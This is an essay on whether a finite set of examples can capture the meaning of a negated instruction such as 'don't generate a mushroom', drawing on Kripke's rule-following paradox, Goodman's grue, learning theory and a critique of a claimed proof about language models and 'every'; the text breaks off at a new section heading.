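# Whether a finite number of examples can capture the meaning of an instruction with negation

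## What "don't generate a mushroom" asks, and what capturing it would mean

An instruction with negation, such as "don't generate a mushroom" typed into a text-to-image program, tells its recipient to leave something out. Developers train these programs by adjusting them until their behaviour fits a large but finite collection of examples. But the instruction covers every picture the program could ever make, including pictures unlike any in the collection. This raises the question of whether a finite number of examples, some obeying the instruction and some breaking it, can capture what it means, and how far anyone can trust a program that learned it that way.

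Saul Kripke, reading Wittgenstein, raised an older form of this question when he argued that no finite record of use settles which rule a person is following. The question also matters in practice for image generators. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) gave six generators pairs of prompts, one asking for a thing and one excluding it ("a desk without a lamp"), and scored the results with automatic image-recognition models. The usual failure was to draw the excluded thing under both prompts, which happened in 8 to 19 per cent of pairs, depending on the generator. The generators almost never drew the thing only when told to leave it out.

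### The logical form of the instruction

Commands are neither true nor false, so it is not obvious that they have a logic. Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, builds one on satisfaction and violation instead. Conditional commands add a third possibility, which he calls avoidance. *From No to Know* (2025), a taxonomy of negation for AI systems that handle text and images together, includes a prompt for a Christmas scene with the instruction that if there is a tree, it should have no ornaments. A picture with an undecorated tree satisfies this instruction, one with a decorated tree violates it, and one with no tree avoids it. The mushroom instruction has no "if", so every output either satisfies or violates it.

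*Compliance and Command I* (Fine, 2018) explains the meaning of a command through the actions that comply with it and those that contravene it. On the simplest version of that idea, the meaning of "don't generate a mushroom" is a division of all possible outputs into those that obey the instruction and those that break it. A permitted example is an output labelled as obeying the instruction, and a forbidden example is one labelled as breaking it. Each example shows which group a single output belongs to.

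The instruction "don't generate a mushroom" requires that no output depict a mushroom. If *M*(*o*) means "*o* depicts a mushroom", the requirement is ∀*o* ¬*M*(*o*). The word "a" means "any" here, so a picture of two mushrooms also violates the instruction. The corresponding statement, "no output depicts a mushroom", is a universal claim, which is a claim about every case in a domain and can be refuted by one counterexample.

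If "don't generate a mushroom" applies to a single picture, looking at that picture is enough to check whether the program obeyed. But the program must still be able to tell whether any picture it could have drawn contains a mushroom. If the instruction applies to all future pictures, checking obedience becomes open-ended too.

The standard illustration of the asymmetry is the claim "All ravens are black", which is, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), refutable but not verifiable. If the claim is false, an ornithologist eventually observes a nonblack raven, which refutes it for good. If it is true, she sees only black ravens, but no finite number of them rules out a white one later. The same holds for pictures under a standing instruction not to generate a mushroom. A single picture with a mushroom violates the instruction, but even a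 billion pictures without one don't guarantee that the next will comply.

### What "mushroom" leaves vague and what "don't" adds

The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, and the extension of "mushroom" has unclear boundaries. A mushroom cloud has a mushroom's shape and name but isn't a fungus. A truffle, like a mushroom, is the fruiting body of a fungus, but it looks like a lump of earth. A mushroom-shaped lamp is a lamp, but a picture of it may well also depict a mushroom.

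All of these doubts arise equally for "generate a mushroom". A user who asked for a mushroom and got the lamp can wonder whether the program obeyed, and so can a user who banned mushrooms and got the lamp. Deciding whether the lamp counts as a mushroom settles both cases, with opposite results, so "don't" adds no vagueness. It reverses the verdict on each picture and applies to every output, whereas a single picture containing a mushroom is enough to satisfy the request.

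Gautam and colleagues show one way to handle borderline cases. They count the thing as present if its recognition score is above an upper threshold and absent if the score is below a lower one, and they leave scores in between unlabelled. In a further 9 to 25 per cent of their pairs, the generator drew the thing when asked, and the score for the excluding prompt fell between the thresholds. These middle scores can reflect either doubtful pictures or doubtful recognition, and Gautam and colleagues warn that their categories are thresholded scores, not human judgements. A teacher can likewise set aside truffles and lamps, and the remaining clear cases will still outnumber any list of examples.

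Some software lets users exclude things without writing "don't". Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt*, a help page for image generation, has users type "a pizza" into one box and "pepperoni" into another. The designers have set up the software to treat anything in the second box as something to leave out. When a user types "don't generate a mushroom" as a sentence, there is no separate box for the negation, so the program has to get the effect of "don't" from its training.

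### Why nobody can label every case

There are only finitely many digital pictures of a given size, but far too many to label them all. A small colour picture, 256 pixels by 256 with three colour channels of 8 bits each, contains 256 × 256 × 3 × 8 = 1,572,864 bits, so there are 2^1,572,864 possible pictures, or about 10^473,479. A labeller who had sorted a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10^26 by now.

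Most of those pictures are coloured noise, but leaving them out hardly helps. If the last bit of each of the 196,608 colour values in a single photograph of a forest floor can be either 0 or 1, the photograph has about 10^59,185 versions, all of which look alike to the eye.

A sensible labeller would label one of those versions and apply the same label to the rest. But they would then already be inferring the labels of unlabelled pictures from a labelled one, using the assumption that pictures that look alike get the same label, which is not itself one of the labels.

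### Sixteen pictures

The inference is easier to study with a set of pictures small enough to list. Suppose pictures differ only in four yes/no features: cap, stem, gills and spots. That makes 2^4 = 16 pictures. To avoid vagueness, suppose also that a mushroom is anything with both a cap and a stem. Then the instruction forbids 4 pictures and permits 12. A teacher labels ten of the 16 pictures: all eight without spots, and the two with spots but neither cap nor stem.

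| | No gills, no spots | Gills, no spots | Spots, no gills | Gills and spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap and stem | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden, but unlabelled | forbidden, but unlabelled |
| Cap only | permitted | permitted | permitted, but unlabelled | permitted, but unlabelled |
| Stem only | permitted | permitted | permitted, but unlabelled | permitted, but unlabelled |
| Neither | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |

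If a rule is any assignment of "permitted" or "forbidden" to all sixteen pictures, there are 2^16 = 65,536 rules. Each newly labelled picture halves the number of rules that fit. After ten labels, six pictures are still unlabelled, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit. Poole and Mackworth give the general count in *7.6 Limitations*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence. With *m* yes/no features there are 2^*m* cases and 2^(2^*m*) rules, and *n* labelled cases fix a rule's answers for only those *n* cases.

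One of the 64 rules is the right one, "no cap with a stem". Another is "no cap with a stem, unless there are spots". A program that followed it would pass on all ten labelled pictures and still produce spotted toadstools. A third forbids all six unlabelled pictures, including four harmless ones. Of the 64 rules, 48 permit at least one of the two spotted mushrooms. For any single unlabelled picture, 32 rules forbid it and 32 permit it, so the labels alone are no evidence of whether it should be forbidden. In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Caltech, Abu-Mostafa (2012) made the same point about unknown functions in general, which can take any value outside the data.

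When several incompatible rules fit all the available evidence, the situation is called underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The entry also distinguishes underdetermination by the evidence to date from underdetermination by all possible evidence. The sixteen pictures are a case of the first, milder kind, because six more labels would resolve it. The real instruction would need more labels than anyone could finish supplying.

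The fact that 64 rules remain does not prove that learning fails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a smaller case of the same design, with eight kinds of porridge described by temperature, colour and smell. After six tastings, four of the 256 possible rules for "tasty" remain. If those four are treated as equally likely, whichever one a learner picks misjudges half the untasted bowls on average. But treating them as equally likely, they argue, in effect assumes that learning is impossible. Poole and Mackworth agree that learning works because some rules are more likely than others. Since all 64 rules fit the ten labels, any preference among them has to come from something other than those labels.

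A learner's choice of rule depends on its hypothesis class and its inductive bias as well as on the examples. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can consider, so a learner that cannot represent an exception for spots will never adopt one. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. It can come from a small hypothesis class or from a preference for short rules. Poole and Mackworth point out that which rule is shortest depends on the features used to describe the cases. In the mushroom case, "cap and stem" is shorter than "cap and stem and no spots", but a learner with a single term for "unspotted thing with cap and stem" could state the wrong rule more briefly than the right one.

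### Four things "capture" can mean

Whether finite examples capture the instruction depends on what "capture" means, and people who disagree about the answer sometimes mean different things by it. The word has at least four possible meanings here, and the same ten labels capture the instruction under some of them but not others.

The strictest standard requires that only one rule be consistent with the examples. The entry on formal learning theory defines this relative to a set of hypotheses. A finite number of observations entails a hypothesis when it is the only member of the set consistent with them. If the set contains all 65,536 rules, sixteen labels are needed to identify one, and ten labels leave 64 rules. Fewer labels may be enough for a smaller set, so whether the examples fix the rule depends on which rules are being considered.

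One may instead ask for identification in the limit, which means that the learner settles on the right rule after finitely many examples and keeps it, without necessarily knowing that it has done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ornithologists. The bold one declares all ravens black after seeing the first black raven and changes her mind only if a nonblack one appears, while the sceptical one declares only what the evidence entails. If all ravens are black, the bold one is right from the start, though never certain, and the sceptic never answers the question. A learner that guesses "cap and stem" after the tenth label is in the bold ornithologist's position. It has the right rule and will keep it, although 63 other rules still fit everything it has seen.

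Engineers more often want a learner that is probably nearly right. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a case drawn at random from some source. *10 Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Lübeck, states the standard as an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for the chance that the examples are unrepresentative. This standard can be lenient. If the six unlabelled pictures make up 1 per cent of the pictures drawn, each of the 64 rules has an error of at most 1 per cent, including the rule that lets both spotted mushrooms through. All of them are therefore nearly right, although 48 break the instruction. David Wolpert, whose theorems Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, preferred to count errors only on cases outside the training examples. By that measure, a rule that gets all six pictures wrong has an error of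 100 per cent.

The last demand is that an observer be able to verify that a program is following the rule. The observer may already know what a mushroom is and what "don't" means, but her evidence is the program's outputs, and she has to establish that none of them, past or future, depicts a mushroom. If the program had a fixed answer to each of a short list of requests, she could check them all. If it can keep producing new pictures indefinitely, then, as with the ravens, she can catch a breach but can't certify that none will come. Giving the program more labelled examples may make a breach less likely, but she still can't rule one out, because a program that has learned exactly the right rule and one that will draw its first mushroom next year can have identical records today.

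## The argument from Wittgenstein, Kripke and Goodman that examples never fix a rule

The sceptical case that examples never fix a rule comes mainly from Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke and Nelson Goodman. Wittgenstein, and Kripke after him, asked what makes it true that a speaker means one rule by her words and not another that agrees with it in every case she has met. Their question applies even to the observer who checks a program's pictures. She knows what "don't generate a mushroom" means, but she learned "mushroom" and "don't" partly from a finite number of examples. Goodman raised a related problem about prediction.

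### The pupil who adds two

In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series in response to orders such as "+2", with exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil thinks he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, since his continuation agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

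The teacher may answer that the right step is the one he meant. But he did not think of the step from 1000 to 1002 when he gave the order, let alone the step from 100,034 to 100,036. He may say instead that he meant the pupil to write the next but one number after every number, and that all the steps follow from this. Wittgenstein replies that what follows from that sentence is itself in question. The pupil could accept the sentence and still write 1004, because he may understand "next but one" in his own way too.

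Section 201 of the book states the general paradox that no rule could determine an action, because any action accords with the rule on some interpretation. Any action would then also conflict with the rule on some other interpretation, so it would make no sense to speak of accord or conflict. Wittgenstein immediately adds that the paradox involves a misunderstanding. His readers disagree about what he took the misunderstanding to be, and about how much of the paradox remains once it is corrected.

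### Quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) develops the paradox into an argument about addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorses neither the sceptical argument nor the solution he finds in Wittgenstein's work, and presents both as what struck him when he read it.

Everyone has done only finitely many additions, so there are numbers larger than any a given person has added. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5. In the past, he suggests, she used "+" for a function called quus, which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

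x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x ⊕ y = 5.

If she meant quus by "+", then 5 is the answer that fits her past meaning, and by answering 125 she has changed the meaning without noticing. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it true that she meant plus. Kripke admits that the suggestion that she meant quus is absurd. Still, if it is false, some fact about her should make it false.

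Her past answers do not settle whether she meant plus or quus, because both give the same result for every sum she has done. At first sight, her past intentions do not settle it either. She never told herself to answer 125 to this particular sum. She intended to apply the same function as before, but in Kripke's words, quoted by Sider, she had given herself "only a finite number of examples" of it.

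She may then reply that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless the heap came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. She learned "count" from finitely many heaps, so her past use of that word also fits both readings. A mental image doesn't settle the meaning either, because a picture in the mind of a mushroom with a red line through it is one more sign, and people can take a sign in more than one way.

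The sceptic lets the speaker use any fact she likes, including facts about her mind that nobody else could observe. Even an omniscient being, he claims, would find nothing that makes it true that she meant plus. He therefore concludes that there is no fact about what she meant, which is a stronger claim than that she cannot know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his target as the idea that there are facts about what expressions mean and what thoughts are about.

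### Grue

Goodman's example is older than Kripke's and concerns prediction. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is green, and therefore also grue. If only instances count, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations lead to different predictions about an emerald first examined after *t*, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

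Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen".

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used "green" in many past predictions and nobody has used "grue". On this view, the difference comes from how people have used the two words, not from the emeralds.

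### Ten thousand pictures without a mushroom

Suppose a program has received the standing instruction "don't generate a mushroom" and has since made 10,000 pictures, none of which shows one. Its record fits the rule "no mushrooms" and the rule "no mushrooms in the first 10,000 pictures, anything afterwards" equally well. It also fits "no grushrooms", where "grushroom" applies to mushrooms in the first 10,000 pictures and to traffic cones in all later ones. From picture 10,001 onwards, a program following that rule could draw mushrooms but would never draw a traffic cone.

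More examples don't remove the difficulty. Let R(*k*) be the rule that forbids mushrooms in the first *k* pictures and permits anything afterwards. Pictures without mushrooms eliminate none of these rules, because all of them permit such pictures. If a teacher shows a mushroom as picture 10,001 and labels it forbidden, she eliminates R(*k*) for every *k* up to 10,000, but not for any larger *k*. In general, if the last mushroom she labelled forbidden was picture *n*, then R(*k*) fits her labels for every *k* from *n* upwards. She can eliminate any particular R(*k*) by labelling a mushroom after picture *k* as forbidden, but no finite number of examples leaves "no mushrooms" as the only possible rule.

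The argument applies even to the sixteen pictures with caps, stems, gills and spots. Labelling all sixteen settles that case completely only if a label given today still holds for the same picture tomorrow, and a sceptic can read "forbidden" in the finished table as "forbidden until Friday".

The teacher could instead add a rule for reading the examples, such as a note that the ban covers every picture and not only the listed ones. This works if the program interprets "every" as she does. But if it learned "every" from examples, those examples were also finite, and they fit a reading in which "every picture" leaves out pictures past some later point. As *Philosophical Investigations* puts it, an interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". A claimed proof from 2026 applies Kripke's argument to language models and concludes that they cannot learn "every" or "never"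 from finite text.

The argument is sound as a point about lists. No finite list logically excludes all the twisted rules, and a note attached to the list becomes one more thing the learner has to understand. But something else might exclude them, which is why the replies all appeal to something besides the list.

### Kripke's question and Hume's

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Goodman's puzzle is also about prediction, since he wanted to know which regularities one may expect to continue. Kripke asked what makes it true that a speaker meant one rule and not another. He used Goodman's word "grue" to explain the difference. A sceptic about prediction asks why one should not expect grass, which has been grue so far, to be grue in future. A sceptic about meaning asks how anyone knows that "green" did not mean grue all along,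 in which case the sky should now be called "green".

In the mushroom case, the observer can answer either question without answering the other. If an infallible source told her exactly what picture 10,001 will look like, and that it will contain a mushroom, she would have nothing left to predict about that picture. She could still ask whether it breaks the instruction or whether the instruction only ever covered the first 10,000. If instead everybody agreed on what the instruction means, a mushroom in picture 10,001 would certainly be a violation, but she would still not know whether there will be one.

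*Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* objects that Kripke calls the problem new while drawing analogies with Quine, Goodman, Hume and perhaps Berkeley, which makes its originality hard to see. At least part of the answer is that Kripke's sceptic doubts something different, and this difference also matters for judging replies. Evidence that trained programs usually generalise well from their examples bears on Hume's question, and is good as far as it goes. But "well" here means "in line with what the instruction means", so using this evidence to answer Kripke's question assumes an answer to it.

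### Dispositions

The most natural reply to Kripke is that the woman meant plus because she would have answered 125 if someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year. Wittgenstein's teacher says something similar when he insists that he already knew the pupil ought to write 1002. Wittgenstein reads this as a claim about what the teacher would have replied if asked, and doesn't doubt that it is true. On the dispositional view, what the woman meant consists in facts of this kind, which cover far more sums than she has actually done.

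Kripke objected that dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A function that agrees with plus on every sum she could manage and differs from it on the rest fits all her dispositions. Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry still means addition but gets some sums wrong. If the answers he is disposed to give determined what he meant, he would mean some other function and all his answers would be correct.

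A defender of the dispositional view can appeal to what the speaker would say under ideal conditions, with a larger brain and no slips. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say, and that one can't specify "no slips" without already knowing which function she means. This reply rests on a point that Blackburn (1984) describes as common ground, that rules determine which uses of a term are correct, while a disposition only determines what someone will do. Reiland (2024), in a survey of the debate, stresses Kripke's further requirement that meaning should guide a speaker and justify her answer from her own point of view.

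These objections do not all apply equally well to an image generator. With the prompt, settings and random seed fixed, a generator will normally produce the same picture again, so it has definite dispositions for a huge number of cases that nobody has tried. If prompts have a maximum length and pictures a fixed size, the number of cases is also finite, and the worry about sums too long to read is much weaker. The worry about mistakes remains. Suppose that the generator would draw a mushroom for the prompt "forest floor after rain" and for no other. Judged only by its dispositions, it perfectly follows the rule "no mushrooms, except for that prompt". Calling the mushroom a mistake requires a standard other than those dispositions, such as the user's instruction or the developer's intention.

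Wittgenstein had also pointed out that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already in it, and forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. Kripke added that whether a movement counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended the machine to do.

A defender of dispositions can therefore grant that the list of 10,000 pictures fixes nothing by itself, and still hold that what the program would draw in untried cases settles which rule it follows. Philosophers still debate this view. Verheggen's collection *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, for example, includes Henry Jackman's chapter "Answering Kripke's Skeptic: Dispositions without 'Dispositionalism'". For an instruction, though, the user's meaning matters most, and the program's dispositions can at best match it.

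### Simplicity and natural properties

Kripke thought that appealing to the simplest rule that fits the examples misses the problem. Plus is simpler than quus, and "no mushrooms" is simpler than "no mushrooms in the first 10,000 pictures, anything afterwards". But simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about what a speaker meant only if there is a fact for the hypotheses to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, a difficulty that arose with the sixteen pictures and arises again with "grue" and "bleen".

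The appeal works better as an answer to Hume's question. An observer who has to bet on picture 10,001 does well to prefer the rule without the arbitrary cut-off, even if she can't prove that this is rational. Her preference is an inductive bias, and she only has to claim that it is reasonable.

David Lewis looked for a difference between the candidates that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, whereas two grue things may have nothing of interest in common. On his view, a word's meaning depends partly on how people use the word and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. Plus and quus fit the woman's use equally well, but she means plus because it is more natural. Naturalness is therefore Lewis's answer to Kripke's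 sceptic, who said that no such extra fact existed.

A cut-off at picture 10,000 is an extremely unnatural boundary, since pictures 9,999 and 10,001 might match in every pixel. Lewis could therefore accept that the list fits countless rules but deny that all of them are plausible candidates for what the user meant. But if naturalness can settle what people mean, it may also make them mean something they didn't have in mind. Biologically, a truffle has much in common with a mushroom, so a user who never thought about truffles might turn out to have banned them. Quine doubted that the complement of a natural kind, such as everything that isn't a mushroom, is itself a natural kind.

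Even if a word has a natural meaning, the learner may not have found it. On Lewis's view, the user's word "mushroom" could have a definite extension while the program relies on some pattern of pixels that no person would pick out.

### McDowell's reading of section 201

Kripke takes Wittgenstein to accept the paradox and then explain how people live with it. John McDowell's "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984) emphasizes what follows the paradox in section 201. There Wittgenstein concludes that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an *interpretation*", and which shows itself in what people call obeying the rule and going against it. On McDowell's reading, the paradox depends on assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. That assumption leads to an endless regress, because every interpretation needs another, so Wittgenstein advises dropping it. A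 walker who has grown up with signposts sees which way the sign points without first choosing between possible readings.

Several nearby passages support this. Wittgenstein writes that someone who teaches by examples and practice does "not communicate less" to the learner than he knows himself. When an imagined opponent suggests that the learner has to guess what the teacher has in mind, Wittgenstein replies that the teacher gives the learner every explanation he could give to himself. Asked how he knows how to continue a pattern, Wittgenstein says that his reasons will soon run out and that he will then act without them. He also distinguishes teaching that covers only the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them.

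McDowell can thus allow that examples convey more than Kripke's sceptic thinks they do. For a person with the right training, a few pictures of mushrooms and a shake of the head may be enough to convey the whole instruction. The pictures do not logically exclude R(10,000), but that rule is not a possibility for such a person. The pupil who wrote 1004 had seen the same examples, but they did not convey the rule to him. McDowell's argument does not establish whether a program resembles the walker or the pupil.

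Other philosophers doubt McDowell's reading of Wittgenstein. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes seriously the objection that it brings back platonism, the view that a rule already contains all its applications, which Wittgenstein had set out to undermine. Zalabardo (2003), in *Wittgenstein on Accord*, argues that neither Kripke nor McDowell gives a satisfactory account of Wittgenstein's view. If McDowell's critics are right, saying "she simply grasps the rule" restates what the sceptic wanted explained.

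### The community's corrections

Kripke modelled the solution he found in Wittgenstein on Hume's. According to the lecture notes *Wittgenstein's Conventionalism and Its Kripke Interpretation*, Hume held that there is no reason to expect the future to be like the past, but that people have to live as if there were. Kripke likewise concedes the sceptic's main point, that no fact about the woman, taken on her own, makes it true that she means plus. He can still explain when other people are entitled to say that she does. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they withdraw it if she starts answering 5. This agreement lets a shopkeeper or a teacher rely on her.

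A person considered in isolation would have only what seems right to her. In support, Kripke could cite section 202, where Wittgenstein says that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because then thinking one was obeying it would be the same as obeying it.

On this view a finite list never fixes the instruction, but users don't need it to. If the program draws a mushroom in picture 10,001 and responds that the ban applied only up to picture 10,000, users will correct it and stop describing it as following the instruction. Examples work as part of a practice in which people keep judging new pictures. A list made last year and then put away is a record of that practice, and it can't settle whether a picture outside the list follows the instruction.

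The community's past verdicts, however, are finite too. Wright (1984) allows that a "thinner" notion of correct usage can survive the sceptical argument, but he holds that the community "ultimately fares no better than the would-be private linguist" on objective meaning, which would settle new cases before anyone judged them. Everything people have said about mushrooms fits both "mushroom" and "grushroom". If they all began tomorrow to ban traffic cones and allow mushrooms, they would agree with one another, and nobody would be left to call it a mistake. McDowell thought this consequence fatal, because a rule that means whatever the community goes on to accept does not bind the community. Kripke answers more modestly that people do agree about new cases most of the time, and that without this agreement there would be no practice of giving and obeying instructions.

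## The claimed proof that language models cannot learn "every" or "never" from finite text

Kripke's argument applies to any speaker and any word. In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) make a narrower claim, for which they offer a mathematical proof. They argue that a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, cannot learn the meaning of "every" from any finite amount of text. They claim the same for "always", "never", "if", "except" and other words whose meaning depends on "every". For many nouns, adjectives and verbs, they think a finite sample is probably enough. On this view, a language model might learn what a mushroom is and still be unable to learn "never generate a mushroom". They give the example of a robot told to tighten every screw of a door and never to walk on an aeroplane wing, where following the instructions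 most of the time isn't enough.

### Strings of blue objects

The proof concerns the sentence "every object is blue". Asher and colleagues describe a possible world by a string of statements, one for each object, such as "*a*₁ is blue, *a*₂ is not blue, *a*₃ is blue". The model trains on strings that describe up to *n* objects and must learn to judge whether "every object is blue" is true in the world a string describes. With ten objects there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible strings, and only one describes a world where the sentence is true.

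"Never generate a mushroom" has the same form. If the objects are pictures and "is blue" becomes "contains no mushroom", then each string records a program's output, and the program follows the instruction if every picture in the record contains no mushroom. The strings already contain the word "not", so the difficulty in this proof comes from "every" rather than negation.

A model that judges all strings of ten objects correctly may have learned only "the first ten objects are blue". To learn "every", it has to judge strings of all lengths correctly, so Asher and colleagues also consider infinite strings. By their Proposition 2, a model that cannot learn the infinite case also fails at some finite length. Any infinite string that isn't entirely blue has a non-blue object at some finite position, so a model that had learned to judge strings of every finite length correctly would have learned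 to judge infinite ones too.

### The two assumptions

Asher and colleagues say that a model "effectively learns" a set of strings if, after a finite amount of training, the strings in the set have a probability above some number α and all other strings do not. α must also be higher than the probability that the strings had before training. The proof shows that a model cannot effectively learn "every object is blue" if it meets either of two conditions.

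One condition is that the model's distributions are *non-degenerate*. Roughly, this means that a string's probability falls below any given threshold if the string is long enough. Proposition 1 states that language models meet this condition because they calculate a string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. For example, if a model gives each statement in an all-blue string a probability of 0.99, a string of 100 statements has a probability of about 0.37, and a string of 1,000 has a probability of about 0.00004. Proposition 3 follows quickly, because for any threshold, a long enough all-blue string has a probability below it.

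The other condition is a *maximum-entropy* prior, under which the model gives all hypotheses equal weight before training. Suppose such a model has learned the right judgement for *n* objects and has to extend it to *n* + *m*. There are 2^*m* ways to continue the all-blue string, and training doesn't connect "every" with the all-blue continuation more than with any other. The proof of Proposition 4 therefore divides the probability of the all-blue string by 2^*m*, which is 1,024 for ten further objects.

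### "Every" in the Borel hierarchy

Proposition 5 extends the result from "every" to other concepts. It uses the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite sequences by how complicated it is to build them from sets whose membership can be settled by a finite stretch of a sequence. "The first ten objects are blue" is at the lowest level, because ten objects are enough to settle it. "Some object is not blue" is one level up, since a finite stretch can confirm it but never refute it. "Every object is blue" is at the same level, but a finite stretch can only refute it, as with the ravens. "Infinitely many objects are blue" is higher still, because no finite stretch can confirm or refute it.

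According to Proposition 5, language models can effectively learn only concepts at the lowest level. Asher and colleagues place the consistency of a conversation and some measures of who is winning an argument at levels above "every". They conclude that these models also cannot fully master conversation.

The claimed proof places "every" correctly in the hierarchy, but that doesn't show that the word is hard to learn. The hierarchy classifies what someone who already understands a question can settle from a finite part of a sequence. The bold ornithologist knows what "all ravens are black" means, although she can never confirm it. The argument that a model cannot learn the word therefore rests on the two assumptions.

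### Equal weights and Carnap's objection

If all hypotheses have equal weight, the training makes no difference to new cases. A hypothesis in this proof amounts to a list of judgements, one for every string. The lists that fit the training strings split evenly on any new string, as the 64 rules did on each unlabelled picture.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this kind of weighting in 1945. In *On Inductive Logic* he considered a world with 101 objects and one property, which has 2^101 complete descriptions, and gave each description the same probability. The probability that the last object has the property is then still 1/2 after the other 100 have been observed, whether all, 50 or none of them had it. Carnap wrote that choosing this measure would amount to the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He preferred to give the same probability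 to each possible *number* of objects with the property, and to divide it equally among the descriptions with that number. If the first 100 objects all have the property, the probability that the last one has it is then 101/102.

Carnap's own measure can still give a universal sentence about infinitely many objects a probability of 0, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. After 100 blue objects, the probability that the next 100 are all blue is about 1/2, and the probability that the next 10,000 are is about 1/100. Carnap settled for predictions about the next case, while Jaakko Hintikka and others later proposed ways to avoid the zero. A simple way to avoid it is to reserve 1 per cent of the probability for "all objects are blue" and otherwise treat the colours as tosses of a fair coin. Ten blue objects in a row then raise the 1 per cent to 91 per cent,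 and twenty raise it to more than 99.9 per cent. Whether finite evidence can support a universal claim therefore depends on the starting weights, and choosing a maximum-entropy prior prevents this support.

Asher and colleagues sensibly treat all continuations of a string as equally likely, since knowing what "every" means gives nobody a reason to expect the next object to be blue. But it doesn't follow that judgements about longer strings are independent of judgements about shorter ones, as they go on to assume. A child who has learned that one red block makes "every block is blue" false for a row of five has a good reason to say the same about a row of six.

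Asher and colleagues describe maximum-entropy priors as usual for this type of language model. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives evidence against this. In one experiment, GPT-2 networks with random settings, which had not been trained on any text, generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols. On average, these were simpler than sequences drawn with equal probability from all possible sequences. Trained GPT-2 models favoured simple sequences even more strongly. The result shows that such networks need not begin by giving all sequences equal weight. It doesn't show that they lean towards the right meaning of "every", because it concerns the sequences they produce, not their hypotheses about the word. A bias towards repetition could even mislead a model into expecting blue after blue.

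In a footnote, Asher and colleagues argue that their result does more than repeat Hume's problem of induction, because it uses particular features of language models and sets a finite limit on what each model can learn. This defence suits Proposition 3 better than Proposition 4, since only Proposition 3 uses how language models calculate probabilities.

### The probability of a string and the answer to a question

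In Proposition 3, the probability of the string itself falls, but judging the string is a different task. With a fair coin, a run of 100 heads has a probability of 1/2^100, yet anyone who reads the record can see that it contains no tails. Likewise, a language model given 1,000 statements and the question "Is everything blue?" only has to produce "yes" or "no". It can give "yes" a probability of 0.99 however improbable the statements were.

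Asher and colleagues do not distinguish the probability that a string is in the set from the probability of the string given the set. At one point they say the model must calculate either one. Their definition of learning uses the second. Infinitely many infinite strings begin with a blue object, and they can't all have a probability above the same α, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. By this definition, no model could learn even "the first object is blue", which is learnable according to their Theorem 2.

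Proposition 1 also has a gap, since a probability can fall forever without approaching 0. If the successive factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product keeps shrinking but never drops below 1/2. This matters less in practice, because real language models assign tiny probabilities to long texts.

Even if these objections are right, a model is still more likely to make a mistake on a longer list. A model that misreads one object in 1,000, for example, has only about a 37 per cent chance of reading 1,000 objects correctly. But people make such mistakes too, and a mistake in a long list isn't evidence of having misunderstood "every".

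### A machine with two states

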